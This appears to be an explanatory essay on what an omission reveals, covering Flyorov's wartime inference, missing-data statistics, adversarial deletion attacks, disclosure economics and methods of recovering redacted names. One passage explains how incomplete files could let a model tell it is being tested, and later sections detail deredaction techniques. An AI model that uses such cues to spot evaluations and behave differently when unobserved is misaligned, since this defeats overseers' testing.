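# Whether information can be hidden from a capable model without the omission becoming evidence

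## How an omission can be evidence

When people withhold information, a reader sometimes notices the gap and learns from it. Intelligence officers and statisticians have long dealt with this problem. Developers of AI language models now face it too, because they delete documents from training data and redact parts of what the models later read. A well-documented case comes from wartime physics.

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak showed that uranium nuclei can split spontaneously, with no neutron striking them. After the German invasion, Flyorov became a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron and tried to follow uranium research in his spare moments. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject, which foreign journals had carried regularly before the war, had disappeared.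 He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who retold the story in a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, thought Flyorov's conclusion was correct.

The letter's effect is less certain. Linda Hall Library's short retelling, *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), says Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether he ever saw the letter. Sergei Kaftanov, the Soviet war leadership's official for science, remembered Flyorov's letters as an essential factor, but Moscow had other evidence by then. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, recorded in 2018, Holloway says that a Soviet agent passed on a British report in October 1941 about the feasibility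 of a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected disinformation, and nothing happened for months. Stalin did not order a project until 28 September 1942.

The inference can be sound even if nobody acted on it, and historians know a good deal about what caused the silence. The historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (*Physics Today*, 1976) traces it to a campaign that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began in 1939. Szilard's first attempt failed because a French group chose to publish. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors, proposing that papers on fission go to his committee before publication. Within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published on the subject, letting some papers through as innocuous and holding back others. The dates fit a Russian history of the institute where Flyorov had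 worked, in which Dyakov and Gurevich (2013) put the disappearance of open uranium papers in mid-1940. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published After World War II* (2024) describes a list of 18 articles and letters that *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, was still holding in March 1946. Two of them, from early 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium.

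### How far a gap should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1:9. The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds a reader should hold afterwards:

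posterior odds = prior odds × P(silence, if there is a programme) / P(silence, if there is none)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Flyorov initially thought there was a 10% chance that a foreign bomb programme existed, and that fission papers would disappear from the journals 90% of the time if it did and 5% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so the disappearance of the papers raises the odds from 1:9 to 18:9, or 2:1, which is a probability of 67%.

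Anyone who treats silence as evidence of a programme must also treat continued publication as evidence against one. Under the same assumptions, continued publication has a probability of 10% with a programme and 95% without, so if the papers had kept coming, Flyorov should have lowered his odds of a programme to about 1:86, a probability of just over 1%.

In practice, most of the difficulty is in estimating the bottom of the fraction, the probability of the silence if there was no programme. Chance is easy to rule out as an explanation for the silence when the normal rate of publication is high. If journals printed two fission papers a month on average (another invented figure), each independently of the rest, the chance of an empty half-year would be e⁻¹², about six in a million. Flyorov also needed to remember the pre-war journals for this reason, because someone who didn't know how often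 such papers used to appear could not have noticed that any were missing.

Other systematic causes of silence are harder to dismiss. A wartime item in TIME reported that two American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications, and that *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it lacked research it could print. A reader who knew this should have expected silence on many subjects, whether or not there was a bomb programme. If the chance of silence without a programme rises from 5% to 45%, the likelihood ratio drops from 18 to 2, and the posterior probability of a programme drops from 67% to 18%.

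An American who looked for new Soviet papers at the end of 1941 would presumably have found a similar gap, and would have been mistaken to conclude from it that the Soviet government was building a bomb. Soviet nuclear research had largely stopped that June because the physicists went to other war work. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, two of the leading Soviet theorists of fission, had sent a journal the second part of a review that year, but it did not appear until 1983.

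Flyorov's conclusion was also more accurate in 1942 than it would have been in 1940. Physicists ran Breit's committee with no government participation, and Weart describes the American government's uranium committee as all but inactive in spring 1940. Holloway dates Roosevelt's decision to go ahead and explore a bomb to October 1941. For more than a year, then, fission papers were missing from the journals although there was no full bomb programme. Their absence most directly supported a narrower claim, that people who understood fission thought it dangerous to publish on. Inferring a government project took further assumptions, which happened to be true by the time Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

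### Content, existence and the fact of withholding

Someone hiding information may want to conceal its content, its existence, or the fact that anything was removed or withheld. A method that conceals one of these can reveal another.

Breit's committee kept the content of research secret, including a measurement by Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Carbon can therefore serve as the moderator of a nuclear reactor, the material that slows neutrons down enough to keep a chain reaction going. German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen of which they never had enough. They could not have worked out the right figure from the absence of papers in *Physical Review*. But Flyorov could tell from that absence that research was being withheld, and he inferred that a programme existed.

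The British had the opposite problem with the 1940 memorandum in which Peierls and Otto Frisch argued that a bomb needs only kilograms of highly enriched uranium, where others had assumed tons. The memorandum's existence was well hidden, because an unannounced secret paper leaves no gap in a journal. But Peierls had already published the method for calculating a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Zeldovich and Khariton used that open paper to reach a figure of 10 kilograms. They worked out the secret's content before the German invasion, months before the British report reached Moscow, and without any sign that there was a secret.

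The blanket censorship that TIME reported was publicly announced, so readers knew that papers were being withheld. They could learn very little about any particular paper, though, because they could not tell from a general rule whether a study of uranium, or of anything else, had been withheld.

Readers who know that something is secret usually try to guess what it is. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia University mistakenly opened a telegram that read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET". Szilard heard of it and took it to mean that the French physicist Frédéric Joliot was working on fission. He was right about Joliot, but Weart found that Joliot began those experiments only after the telegram's addressee had left Paris, and that it is not clear what the message referred to. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, and he seems to have based his guess on what he already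 believed. Such an inference depends heavily on who draws it, and one correct guess is weak evidence that the method works.

### Where a language model gets its information

A language model is a program that predicts text, and most of the information it can draw on comes from pretraining. The developer gathers a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the ones before it. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions, the parameters encode a great deal about the world, but not as documents the model could look through. A developer can withhold information at this stage by data filtering, which removes chosen documents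 or passages before training starts.

Data filters are crude, so what goes missing depends on the filter's rule as well as on the developer's purpose. A reader trying to explain a gap has to allow for both. Stanford HAI's *Borrowing from the Law to Filter Training Data for Foundation Models* (2022) describes work by Peter Henderson, Mark Krass and colleagues, who collected a large set of legal documents and examined how common filters would treat them. Filters against toxic language could have removed important portions of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case that led to the desegregation of American schools. The filters also tended to remove offensive language from short texts but leave it in long ones.

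Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as example answers written by people. During fine-tuning, the developer can leave a subject out or apply unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The developer can also train the model to decline certain questions, which conceals information from the user, though the model may still have it.

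When someone asks the finished model a question, it also works from its context window: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Nothing in the window changes the parameters. Withholding information at this point is ordinary redaction, which means removing or covering part of a document before someone reads it. Many models can also use search tools. The model writes a query, other software runs it, and the results go into the context window. A developer can switch the tool off, block certain sites or exclude pages published after a given date. A fact that the developer filtered out of pretraining can still reach the model through search unless the developer blocks it there too.

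Flyorov had to compare the current journal issues with his memory of how often fission papers used to appear. Pretraining could give a model something like that memory, a statistical sense of what a complete medical record or email thread normally contains. The model could then compare the incomplete record in its context window with what such records usually include. A gap in the pretraining text is harder to detect because the model can't look back through that text. It would have to rely on indirect signs, such as documents that refer to the missing ones.

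### Reasons for withholding

Which of the three things most needs hiding depends on why the developer or document holder is withholding information. When the reason is privacy, it is usually the content. A court that replaces a name with a pseudonym seldom minds that readers can see the replacement, but the replacement still carries information. Henderson and colleagues trained a model that predicted with 80% accuracy whether a paragraph in an immigration case should use a pseudonym, and Stanford HAI reports that mentions of asylum and torture made a pseudonym more likely than mentions of criminal offences did. By Bayes' rule, a reader who sees only the pseudonym therefore has some reason to suspect a claim of torture, though the accuracy figure is not a measure of how strong that reason is.

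Hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, also calls for hiding content. This was Szilard's concern in 1939, when hiding the existence of fission would have achieved little because every physicist knew of it. Official secrecy often extends to the existence of a programme or a source, because knowing that it exists may help an adversary as much as knowing the details.

Hiding the fact that something has been withheld matters most in tests of AI models. An examiner who wants to know whether a model can solve a problem has to keep the published solution out of its training data, since otherwise the score may measure recall. But to learn how a model behaves when it appears to be unobserved, the examiner has to hide the fact that it is being tested. If oddly incomplete sets of files are more common in tests than in real work, an incomplete set is evidence of a test, even if the model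 never learns what the missing files contain.

An absence should change what a capable reader believes whenever it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival, given everything else the reader knows. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. A capable reader here is one who can notice the gap, estimate how often such gaps occur, and consider ordinary explanations for it. Statisticians who study skipped survey questions similarly classify missing answers by whether the chance of a blank depends on the answer it hides. To avoid giving evidence, a concealer must make the gap about as likely when there is nothing behind it as when there is something. American fission research did not meet this requirement in 1940, when publication on a busy subject largely stopped within a few weeks.

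## What missing data reveals about the data that is missing

Statisticians first encountered missing data in surveys and medical records, where usually nobody is hiding anything, and they wanted to know when they could safely ignore it. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), Donald Rubin sorted missing values by what their absence depends on. His categories also apply to a set of redacted documents.

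Let X stand for the complete data, including the parts a reader can't see. X_obs is the visible part and X_mis the hidden part. M is the missingness pattern, a list with a 1 for every hidden item and a 0 for every visible one. Data is missing completely at random (MCAR) if the pattern has nothing to do with the data:

P(M | X) = P(M)

It is missing at random (MAR) if the pattern may depend on visible values but, given those, not on hidden ones:

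P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs)

Anything else is missing not at random (MNAR), which means that P(M | X) still depends on X_mis when the reader already knows X_obs.

If somebody spills coffee on a few forms in a salary survey, the lost answers are missing completely at random. If older people skip the salary question more often, but high and low earners of the same age skip it equally often, the answers are missing at random, as long as the survey records everyone's age. That term is badly chosen, since data that is "missing at random" can be missing for a systematic reason. If high earners skip the question more often than low earners of the same age, the answers are missing not at random, and a blank is a reason to suspect a high salary.

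### Gaps that bear on something else

Rubin's categories describe how a gap relates to the data set it belongs to. Often the reader cares about some further question, such as whether a patient is badly hurt. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, give a definition for that case. Call the quantity of interest Y. Missingness is uninformative about Y if

P(Y | X_obs, M) = P(Y | X_obs)

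for every pattern that can occur. Otherwise it is informative, and a forecaster who has already used all the visible values should still change the forecast after looking at which values are missing.

Data can be missing at random and still be informative. Suppose a doctor asks patients whether they take anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting, and patients with a brain injury are often unable to reply. Suppose the ability to reply depends on the injury and not on the drugs, and the hospital's database eventually records every diagnosis. The blank answers in the database are missing at random, because the probability of a blank depends only on the diagnosis, which is recorded. But the doctor at the bedside doesn't have the diagnosis yet, so for the doctor a blank is evidence of an injury. Data can also be missing not at random and be uninformative about a particular question. If high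 earners hide their salaries, the salaries are missing not at random, but the blanks don't help someone who wants to know the respondents' blood types.

Catoire and colleagues applied their definition to 678 patients admitted to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents between 2017 and 2019. Of these, 147 turned out to have severe injuries. The record included an item for hypoxaemia, meaning that the patient needed extra oxygen to keep a normal level in the blood. It was blank for 48 of the 147 severe cases (32.7%) and 73 of the 531 others (13.7%), so the likelihood ratio of a blank is about 2.4. Among patients with a blank, 40% had severe injuries, compared with 18% of those with an entry.

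In this data set, a forecaster learned more from whether the hypoxaemia entry was blank than from what it contained. Where staff had filled it in, 9 of 99 severe cases and 41 of 458 other patients had hypoxaemia, which is 9% in both groups, though nine cases are too few for a precise comparison.

Readers need more than a plausible explanation for a gap to know which way to update. In Catoire and colleagues' data, oxygen readings were missing more often for badly hurt patients. Catoire and colleagues also mention that staff may skip the reading when a patient doesn't look badly hurt, and a reader who relied on that explanation would have wrongly taken a blank as reassuring.

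The gain in forecasting was also modest. Catoire and colleagues scored several methods by the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better). Fitting a separate model to each pattern of blanks scored 0.165, slightly better than the score of about 0.170 from giving every patient the same 21.7% chance of severe injury. Filling in the blanks with plausible values while ignoring the pattern scored 0.228. A third method, which filled in the blanks and also used the pattern, did worst, at 0.299, probably because its model had the wrong form. The blanks clearly carried information about injury, but it was hard to turn that into good predictions from a few hundred records.

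Such evidence can also go out of date. If the hospital started taking the oxygen reading from everyone, a blank would no longer mean what it meant in 2019, but a forecaster trained on the old records would still treat it as if it did. Catoire and colleagues call this missingness shift. A reader who has learned one censor's habits can make the same mistake when the censor changes the rules or is replaced.

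### A censor and 1,000 records

Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are sensitive. A censor redacts 90% of the sensitive ones, which is 45, and 2% of the other 950, which is 19, out of caution or by mistake. Of the 64 records the reader sees are redacted, 45 are sensitive, or 70%. Of the 936 visible records, only 5 are sensitive, or 0.5%.

A sensitive record is 45 times as likely to be redacted as a harmless one (90% against 2%), so a redaction raises the odds that a record is sensitive from 1:19 to 45:19. The reader can now tell fairly well which records are sensitive without having read any of the redacted text.

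The censor's thoroughness has little effect on this result. If the censor caught only 60% of the sensitive records, 30 of 49 redactions, or 61%, would still cover something sensitive. Redacting more harmless records makes a much bigger difference, because there are 19 of them for every sensitive one. With 10% of the harmless records redacted instead of 2%, the sensitive share of the redactions falls from 70% to 32%. A censor can therefore redact harmless records at random as cover.

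These redacted records are missing not at random, provided that nothing visible in a record shows whether it is sensitive. Another censor might choose records by file label. Suppose 40 of the 50 sensitive records are in a file of 100 marked "security", and the censor redacts 60 randomly chosen records from that file and none from outside it. About 40% of the redacted records will be sensitive (24 of 60), as will about 40% of the records still visible in the file (16 of 40). The redacted records are then missing at random, and a reader who has seen the label learns nothing more from the redaction about whether a record is sensitive.

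*The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, calling missing data informative whenever the pattern of missing values and the outcome are statistically dependent, whatever the visible values already show. The second pattern still counts as informative under that definition, because 40% of redacted records are sensitive, compared with about 3% of all visible ones. But that difference mostly reflects the effect of the label. The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether a redaction reveals anything, because the reader would have seen the label anyway.

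### Why the visible records cannot settle the matter

The 70% figure came from knowing that the censor redacts 90% of sensitive records and 2% of harmless ones. A reader who has only the redacted collection doesn't know those rates. They see 5 sensitive records, 931 harmless ones and 64 blanks, and many different policies would produce those numbers on average.

| Supposed policy | Sensitive records in total | Sensitive among the 64 redacted |
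|---|---|---|
| Redact 6.4% of all records by lot | 5.3 | 0.3 (0.5%) |
| Redact 90% of sensitive and 2% of harmless records | 50 | 45 (70%) |
| Redact 93% of sensitive records and no harmless ones | 69 | 64 (100%) |
| Redact 6.4% of harmless records and no sensitive ones | 5 | 0 (0%) |

Without an assumption about the policy, the reader can say only that the collection holds between 5 and 69 sensitive records.

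Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that the difficulty is general. Any joint model of the data and the missingness pattern splits into three factors:

P(X_obs, X_mis, M) = P(M) × P(X_obs | M) × P(X_mis | X_obs, M)

P(M) is how often each pattern occurs, and P(X_obs | M) is the distribution of the visible values within each pattern. A reader can check both against the data. The last factor is the distribution of the hidden values within each pattern, and the visible values provide no evidence about it.

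Any fitted model in which data is missing not at random can be converted into one in which it is missing at random. The new model keeps the two factors that the reader can check and replaces the last one with P(X_mis | X_obs), obtained by averaging the fitted model over the patterns. This makes the data missing at random because the hidden values no longer depend on the pattern once the visible values are known. Summing the last factor over all possible hidden values gives 1 in both models, so the change does not affect the probability of the visible data. The two models therefore fit the visible data equally well, however much of it there is, but can disagree completely about the hidden values.

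Molenberghs and colleagues illustrated this with a survey that the Slovenian government commissioned a month before the country's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. It asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would attend the vote. Both answers mattered because the government had decided to count staying at home as a "no". Many people answered "don't know" to one question or the other. Leaving out everyone with an incomplete answer gave an estimate of 92.8% in favour, which is higher than the 90.4% that would have resulted if every unknown answer had been a "yes". If every unknown answer had been a "no", the result would have been 69.4%. In 1995, Rubin and colleagues got 89.2% by assuming that the answers were missing at random, and 78.2% from a model that let a "don't know" depend on the hidden answer.

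The actual result was 88.5%, so the missing-at-random assumption worked well. But the survey could not have shown this in advance. Molenberghs and colleagues compared models that reproduced the recorded answers perfectly but filled in the missing ones very differently, and only the plebiscite showed which estimate was close. The result also gives little reason to trust the assumption when reading redacted documents, because a competent censor chooses what to redact by its content, whereas most people who told the pollsters "don't know" were not trying to hide a particular answer.

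No reader, however capable, can recover the censor's policy from the redacted collection alone. More intelligence or computing power helps a reader use the visible text, for instance to guess a redacted name from the sentence around it. But to learn the policy, the reader needs outside knowledge, such as a rule that lists the permitted grounds for redaction, a leaked copy of a few pages, or experience of how censors usually behave. A language model might have some of this experience from its training data.

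Van Ness and colleagues also note that nobody can test whether data is missing at random or not at random, since the test would need the hidden values. They point out that a reader can test whether gaps are associated with an outcome that is always visible. The Bordeaux figures exist because the hospital eventually recorded how badly every patient was injured. Old redacted files can be checked in the same way once an archive publishes them in full, since a reader can then count how often the censor covered each kind of passage. The count is a good guide to newer files only if the redaction policy has stayed the same.

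### Gaps that someone chose in order to mislead

If a reader has to make assumptions about why data is missing, someone who controls the gaps can exploit those assumptions. In *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues studied a dishonest data supplier who can delete entries but cannot change or invent them. The modeller who receives the data has to handle the blanks to fit a statistical model. Common methods are to drop every row that has a blank or to replace each blank with its column's average. A more elaborate method, MICE, predicts each blank from the other columns. The first two are generally safe only under strong assumptions about why entries are missing, and a supplier can deliberately violate those assumptions.

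The supplier, who has the complete data, first chooses the conclusion the modeller should reach. A program then searches for a deletion rule, which gives each entry a probability of being deleted. For each candidate rule, it simulates what the modeller would do with the resulting data, measures how far the fitted model is from the chosen conclusion, and adjusts the rule to reduce that distance while deleting as little as possible. In the simplest case, the modeller drops incomplete rows. Each row then counts in proportion to its chance of staying complete, so deleting entries reweights the evidence.

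Koyuncu and colleagues first tried to make an important variable look irrelevant. In each of four real data sets, they picked a variable with a highly significant effect, and the supplier deleted some of its values. The effect stopped being statistically significant whenever the supplier had correctly anticipated how the modeller would handle the blanks. This usually required deleting between 4.5% and 18.1% of the variable's values, though one case required 40.2%. Deleting the same number of values at random never worked. The result depended on which values were missing, so a modeller who looked only at the percentage of blanks would have had no warning.

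Their other experiment used records of 11,400 pairs of twins who each weighed under 2 kg at birth. Mortality was 17.69% among the lighter twins and 16.08% among the heavier ones, a reduction of 1.61 percentage points. The supplier wanted the modeller to find that being the heavier twin went with a 10-point increase in mortality, and so deleted 7.2% of the entries in two columns, the length of the pregnancy and the mother's weight gain. Four estimation methods, all with blanks replaced by column averages, then gave increases of 7.7 to 10.5 points. With random deletions, the same methods gave reductions of 1.0 to 2.6 points.

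The attack weakened when the supplier controlled less of the data. When the supplier controlled only a quarter of the rows, three of the methods still gave the wrong sign, but showed increases of only about 2 points, and the fourth showed a reduction of 1.5, close to the truth. MICE resisted better than the simpler procedures, although attacks designed for a modeller who drops rows defeated it on two of the four data sets in the first experiment. Koyuncu and colleagues expect more resistance from methods that model the reasons for the blanks together with the data. Those methods also need assumptions, for the reason Molenberghs and colleagues proved.

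The censor with 1,000 records unintentionally revealed information. The supplier of the twin data deliberately misled the modeller by leaving entries out, even though every entry the modeller could see was correct. A reader who is confident about why data is missing can therefore end up worse off than one who never tried to interpret the gap.

### When silence is a choice

A reader can sometimes infer a withholder's policy from the withholder's interests. In economics, for example, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) consider sellers who know the quality of their goods. They argue that buyers should take a seller's silence as bad news, and that almost every seller will therefore disclose that quality.

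Suppose the quality of a seller's goods is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it to buyers at no cost or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth.

If all sellers kept silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5, and every seller with goods worth more than that would do better to disclose. The remaining silent sellers would all have goods worth 0.5 or less, so buyers would pay them only 0.25. Sellers with goods worth between 0.25 and 0.5 would then disclose too, and the price for silent sellers would fall to 0.125. The same happens at any threshold t above 0. If the silent sellers were all those with quality below t, buyers would pay them t/2, and a seller just below t would gain by disclosing. The only stable threshold is therefore 0, where buyers treat a silent seller's goods as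 worthless and only a seller whose goods are worthless has nothing to gain by disclosing.

Economists call this unravelling. It tells the reader a great deal for very little effort, because the reader doesn't need to have seen any past disclosures. For the same reason, explaining some gaps can expose others. If an archive gives a harmless reason for a redaction whenever it has one, such as "home address", its unexplained redactions will look worse than if it had explained none.

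The argument needs strong assumptions, though. Readers must be sceptical, know which way the sender wants to push their beliefs, and be sure that the sender has something to disclose. Disclosure must also be easy and believable.

### Senders who may have nothing to disclose

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye removed the last of these assumptions in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). If senders may not have the information, and cannot prove that they lack it, their silence remains ambiguous. A sender with bad news can then stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

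In a simple version, quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, but the seller knows it only half the time. Call the price that buyers pay a silent seller t. An informed seller discloses if the quality is above t and keeps quiet if it is below, so t is also the threshold for disclosure. Two groups are then silent. Uninformed sellers make up half of all sellers, and their goods are worth 0.5 on average. Informed sellers with quality below t make up a share of t/2, and their goods are worth t/2 on average. The price of silence has to equal the average over both groups:

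t = (½ × ½ + t/2 × t/2) / (½ + t/2) = (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t)

Multiplying out gives 2t + 2t² = 1 + t², or t² + 2t − 1 = 0. The positive solution is t = √2 − 1, about 0.41.

So informed sellers whose goods are worth less than 0.41 say nothing, and unravelling stops there. Silence is still mildly bad news, since it lowers the buyers' estimate from 0.5 to 0.41. It also makes it less likely that the seller knows anything, because most informed sellers would have spoken. About 71% of all sellers are silent, and only 29% of the silent ones are informed, compared with 50% of all sellers.

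Uninformed sellers get less than their goods are worth on average because buyers can't distinguish them from informed sellers who are hiding bad news. An uninformed seller's goods are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 0.41. The informed sellers who hide bad news also get 0.41, for goods worth about 0.21 on average.

If sellers are informed with probability p, the same calculation gives a threshold of √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). The threshold falls slowly as p rises. It is 0.24 when 90% of sellers are informed, and still 0.09 when 99% are. Even a slight chance that a sender has no information therefore protects some senders who do. The Soviet silence on fission in late 1941 was largely due to having nothing to report.

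### How sceptical people are in practice

Both versions of the argument assume that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with people in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round one participant, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or withhold it. Another participant, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. A session ran for 45 rounds, and participants received their earnings in cash.

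The theory predicts that receivers in this game should guess 1 when a sender doesn't report. If nobody reported, the best guess would be 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 should report. The average of the remaining numbers is 2, so a sender with a 3 should report too. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5, so a sender with a 2 should report as well. Only a sender with a 1 has no reason to report.

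Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but they withheld more than the lowest number, the only one the theory predicts would stay hidden. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected the other side to do. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to guess high about a withheld number, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough. Their guesses matched their stated beliefs about the withheld numbers, so the error was in their beliefs rather than in how they acted on them.

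Senders with low numbers gain by withholding them if receivers guess too high after a silence. Suppose receivers typically guess 2.5. Senders with a 1 or a 2 then do better by saying nothing, so the withheld numbers average about 1.5 and receivers overestimate them by about a point, round after round. The unravelling stops because senders are responding sensibly to how receivers behave.

Silence failed as evidence here for a different reason from the one Dye described. Every sender in the laboratory had a number, and the receivers knew this, so no silence had an innocent explanation. The receivers knew as much about the sender's interests as Grossman and Milgrom require, but they still didn't make full use of that knowledge. Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when receivers did not get repeated feedback on what the withheld numbers had been. A concealer who is counting on a trusting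 reader should therefore worry about one who has seen many past silences and learned what was withheld each time.

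## Recovering names and text from redacted documents

Someone reading a redacted document, whether a person or a language model, usually has more to go on than a buyer who can only draw inferences from a seller's silence. The reader can see the length of the black bar and the letters on either side of it, and can also use the rest of the sentence, the rest of the file, and anything else published on the subject. A censor can redraw a mark that reveals too much, but that won't help if the surviving text gives the answer away.

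### Text left under the bar

A PDF page is a list of drawing instructions, such as where to put each letter and where to draw a rectangle. Some redaction tools draw a black rectangle over the text but leave the letters in the file, so a reader can copy the line and paste the hidden words elsewhere.

Infowarrior's *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures*, a 2011 survey of US court filings, estimated that thousands of documents in the federal courts' online system, and probably tens of thousands, had failed redactions. The exposed text included medical details and the names of witnesses and jurors. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) searched an archive of about 10 million court documents and found 6,541 names that were covered by black bars but still in the files. Two of the 11 popular redaction tools they tested left the text in place.

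The US Justice Department made the same mistake when it released its files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019. According to the broadcaster KEYT, readers could recover some of the redacted text by copying and pasting it. The department also published the names of survivors who had wanted to stay anonymous, while blacking out whole pages elsewhere. Fortune's *Ghislaine Maxwell claimed substantial new evidence should set her free* (2025) reports that the department missed Congress's deadline and blamed the delay on the time needed to obscure victims' names and other identifying details.

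A redaction bar does little except show where to look if the text under it is still in the file. Recovering a name takes more work if it has been deleted.

### The width of the bar

In most typefaces, letters differ in width. In Times New Roman, an "m" is almost three times as wide as an "i". In 12-point type, the name "Allen" is about 9.4 mm wide and "Brown" about 11.5 mm, though both have five letters. A bar that exactly covers a name therefore reveals the name's width. Even if the bar is a little too long, a reader can still work out the width from the gap between the words on either side.

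Lopresti and Spitz (2005), in *Information leakage through document redaction*, described how to use the width of the gap to identify redacted words on scanned pages. The reader identifies the font and its size, measures the gap, sets each candidate word in the same type, and rules out the ones that don't fit. A match proves little by itself because different words can have the same width, as "martian", "templar" and "mineral" do in Times New Roman. The method is also much weaker on typewriter-style fonts such as Courier, where every letter has the same width and the gap shows only how many letters are missing.

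The best-known demonstration came in May 2004, at the Eurocrypt cryptography conference. Claire Whelan, a graduate student at Dublin City University, and her supervisor David Naccache had worked on a declassified intelligence memo to President George W. Bush about Osama bin Laden's plans to attack the United States. In one sentence, an Egyptian militant "told an [one word blotted out] service" about a plan.

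Markoff (2004) reports in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words* that the researchers straightened the copy, which was tilted by about half a degree, and then identified the font as Arial. They compared the width of the blot with that of every word in a dictionary, allowing an error of three pixels. According to Butler (2004), in *US intelligence exposed as student decodes Iraq memo*, 1,530 words fit. A program that checked grammar cut these to 346, and a person reading the list cut them to seven: Ugandan, Ukrainian, Egyptian, uninvited, incursive, indebted and unofficial.

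Naccache and Whelan chose "Egyptian" over "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because Ukraine and Uganda were less likely to have had such information. The visible word "an" also supports "Egyptian", since "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" begin with a "y" sound and take "a". The answer is very plausible, but neither Markoff nor Butler reports that anyone in government confirmed it.

They used the same method to pick South Korea as the country whose name was missing from a Defense Department memo about Iraq's military use of civilian helicopters. Naccache acknowledged that the technique fails on more than two or three consecutive words. A bar over several words shows only their combined width, and the number of combinations that fit grows very quickly with the number of words.

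### Counting the clues in bits

Different kinds of clues can be compared in bits. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely candidates, so a clue that cuts a list from N names to n provides log₂(N/n) bits.

Suppose a report hides the name of one of a company's 2,000 employees, and at first all of them are equally likely. Picking out one person takes log₂(2,000), or about 11 bits. Suppose 40 of the names fit the width of the bar, and the surrounding sentence makes clear that the person worked nights in the warehouse, which is true of only two of the 40. Then:

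log₂(2,000/40) + log₂(40/2) + log₂(2) ≈ 5.6 + 4.3 + 1 ≈ 11

The length of the bar has supplied 5.6 bits and the surviving text 4.3, so the reader needs one more bit to identify the name. If the censor had made every bar the same length, the reader would have had only the sentence to work with, and about 100 people would have remained, assuming that night workers' names are no longer or shorter than anyone else's. If the censor had instead removed the reference to the warehouse and kept the bar as it was, 40 would have remained.

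By the same arithmetic, narrowing Whelan's list of 1,530 words for the bin Laden memo to one word took 10.6 bits of information, little of which depended on the blot. Grammar supplied 2.1 bits, a person's sense of what the sentence could mean supplied 5.6, and a judgement about which country's intelligence service would have known supplied the last 2.8. A standard-length blot would have made the starting list far longer, but it would not have removed any of these clues.

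### The letters beside the bar

Bland and colleagues found another leak in PDFs made with Microsoft Word. Word lays out text using letter widths that differ slightly from those in the font it stores in the PDF. As it saves the file, it keeps a running total of the discrepancy along each line. When the total passes a small threshold, Word shifts the next letter to compensate and resets the total. In 12-point type, one unit of movement is about 0.004 mm, which is too small to see, but anyone can read the size of each shift in the file.

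When someone redacts a PDF made in Word, many tools delete the name but leave the visible letters exactly where they were. Word positioned those letters while the name was still on the line, so only some names could have produced that spacing. This clue doesn't depend on what the surviving text means, and changing the length of the redaction bar does not remove it.

To see how much this gives away, Bland and colleagues simulated redactions of surnames in New York Times articles, using a list of 151,671 American surnames. Because some surnames are so much more common than others, identifying one takes 13.1 bits on average. These are their results for 10-point type, where the best guess is the most common surname that fits:

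| Font and clues available | Bits revealed, out of 13.1 | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Times New Roman, width only | 7.8 | 28% |
| Times New Roman, width and Word's adjustments (2007–2016 versions) | 10.8 | 59% |
| Calibri, width only | 11.4 | 66% |
| Calibri, width and Word's adjustments (2007–2016 versions) | 12.2 | 81% |

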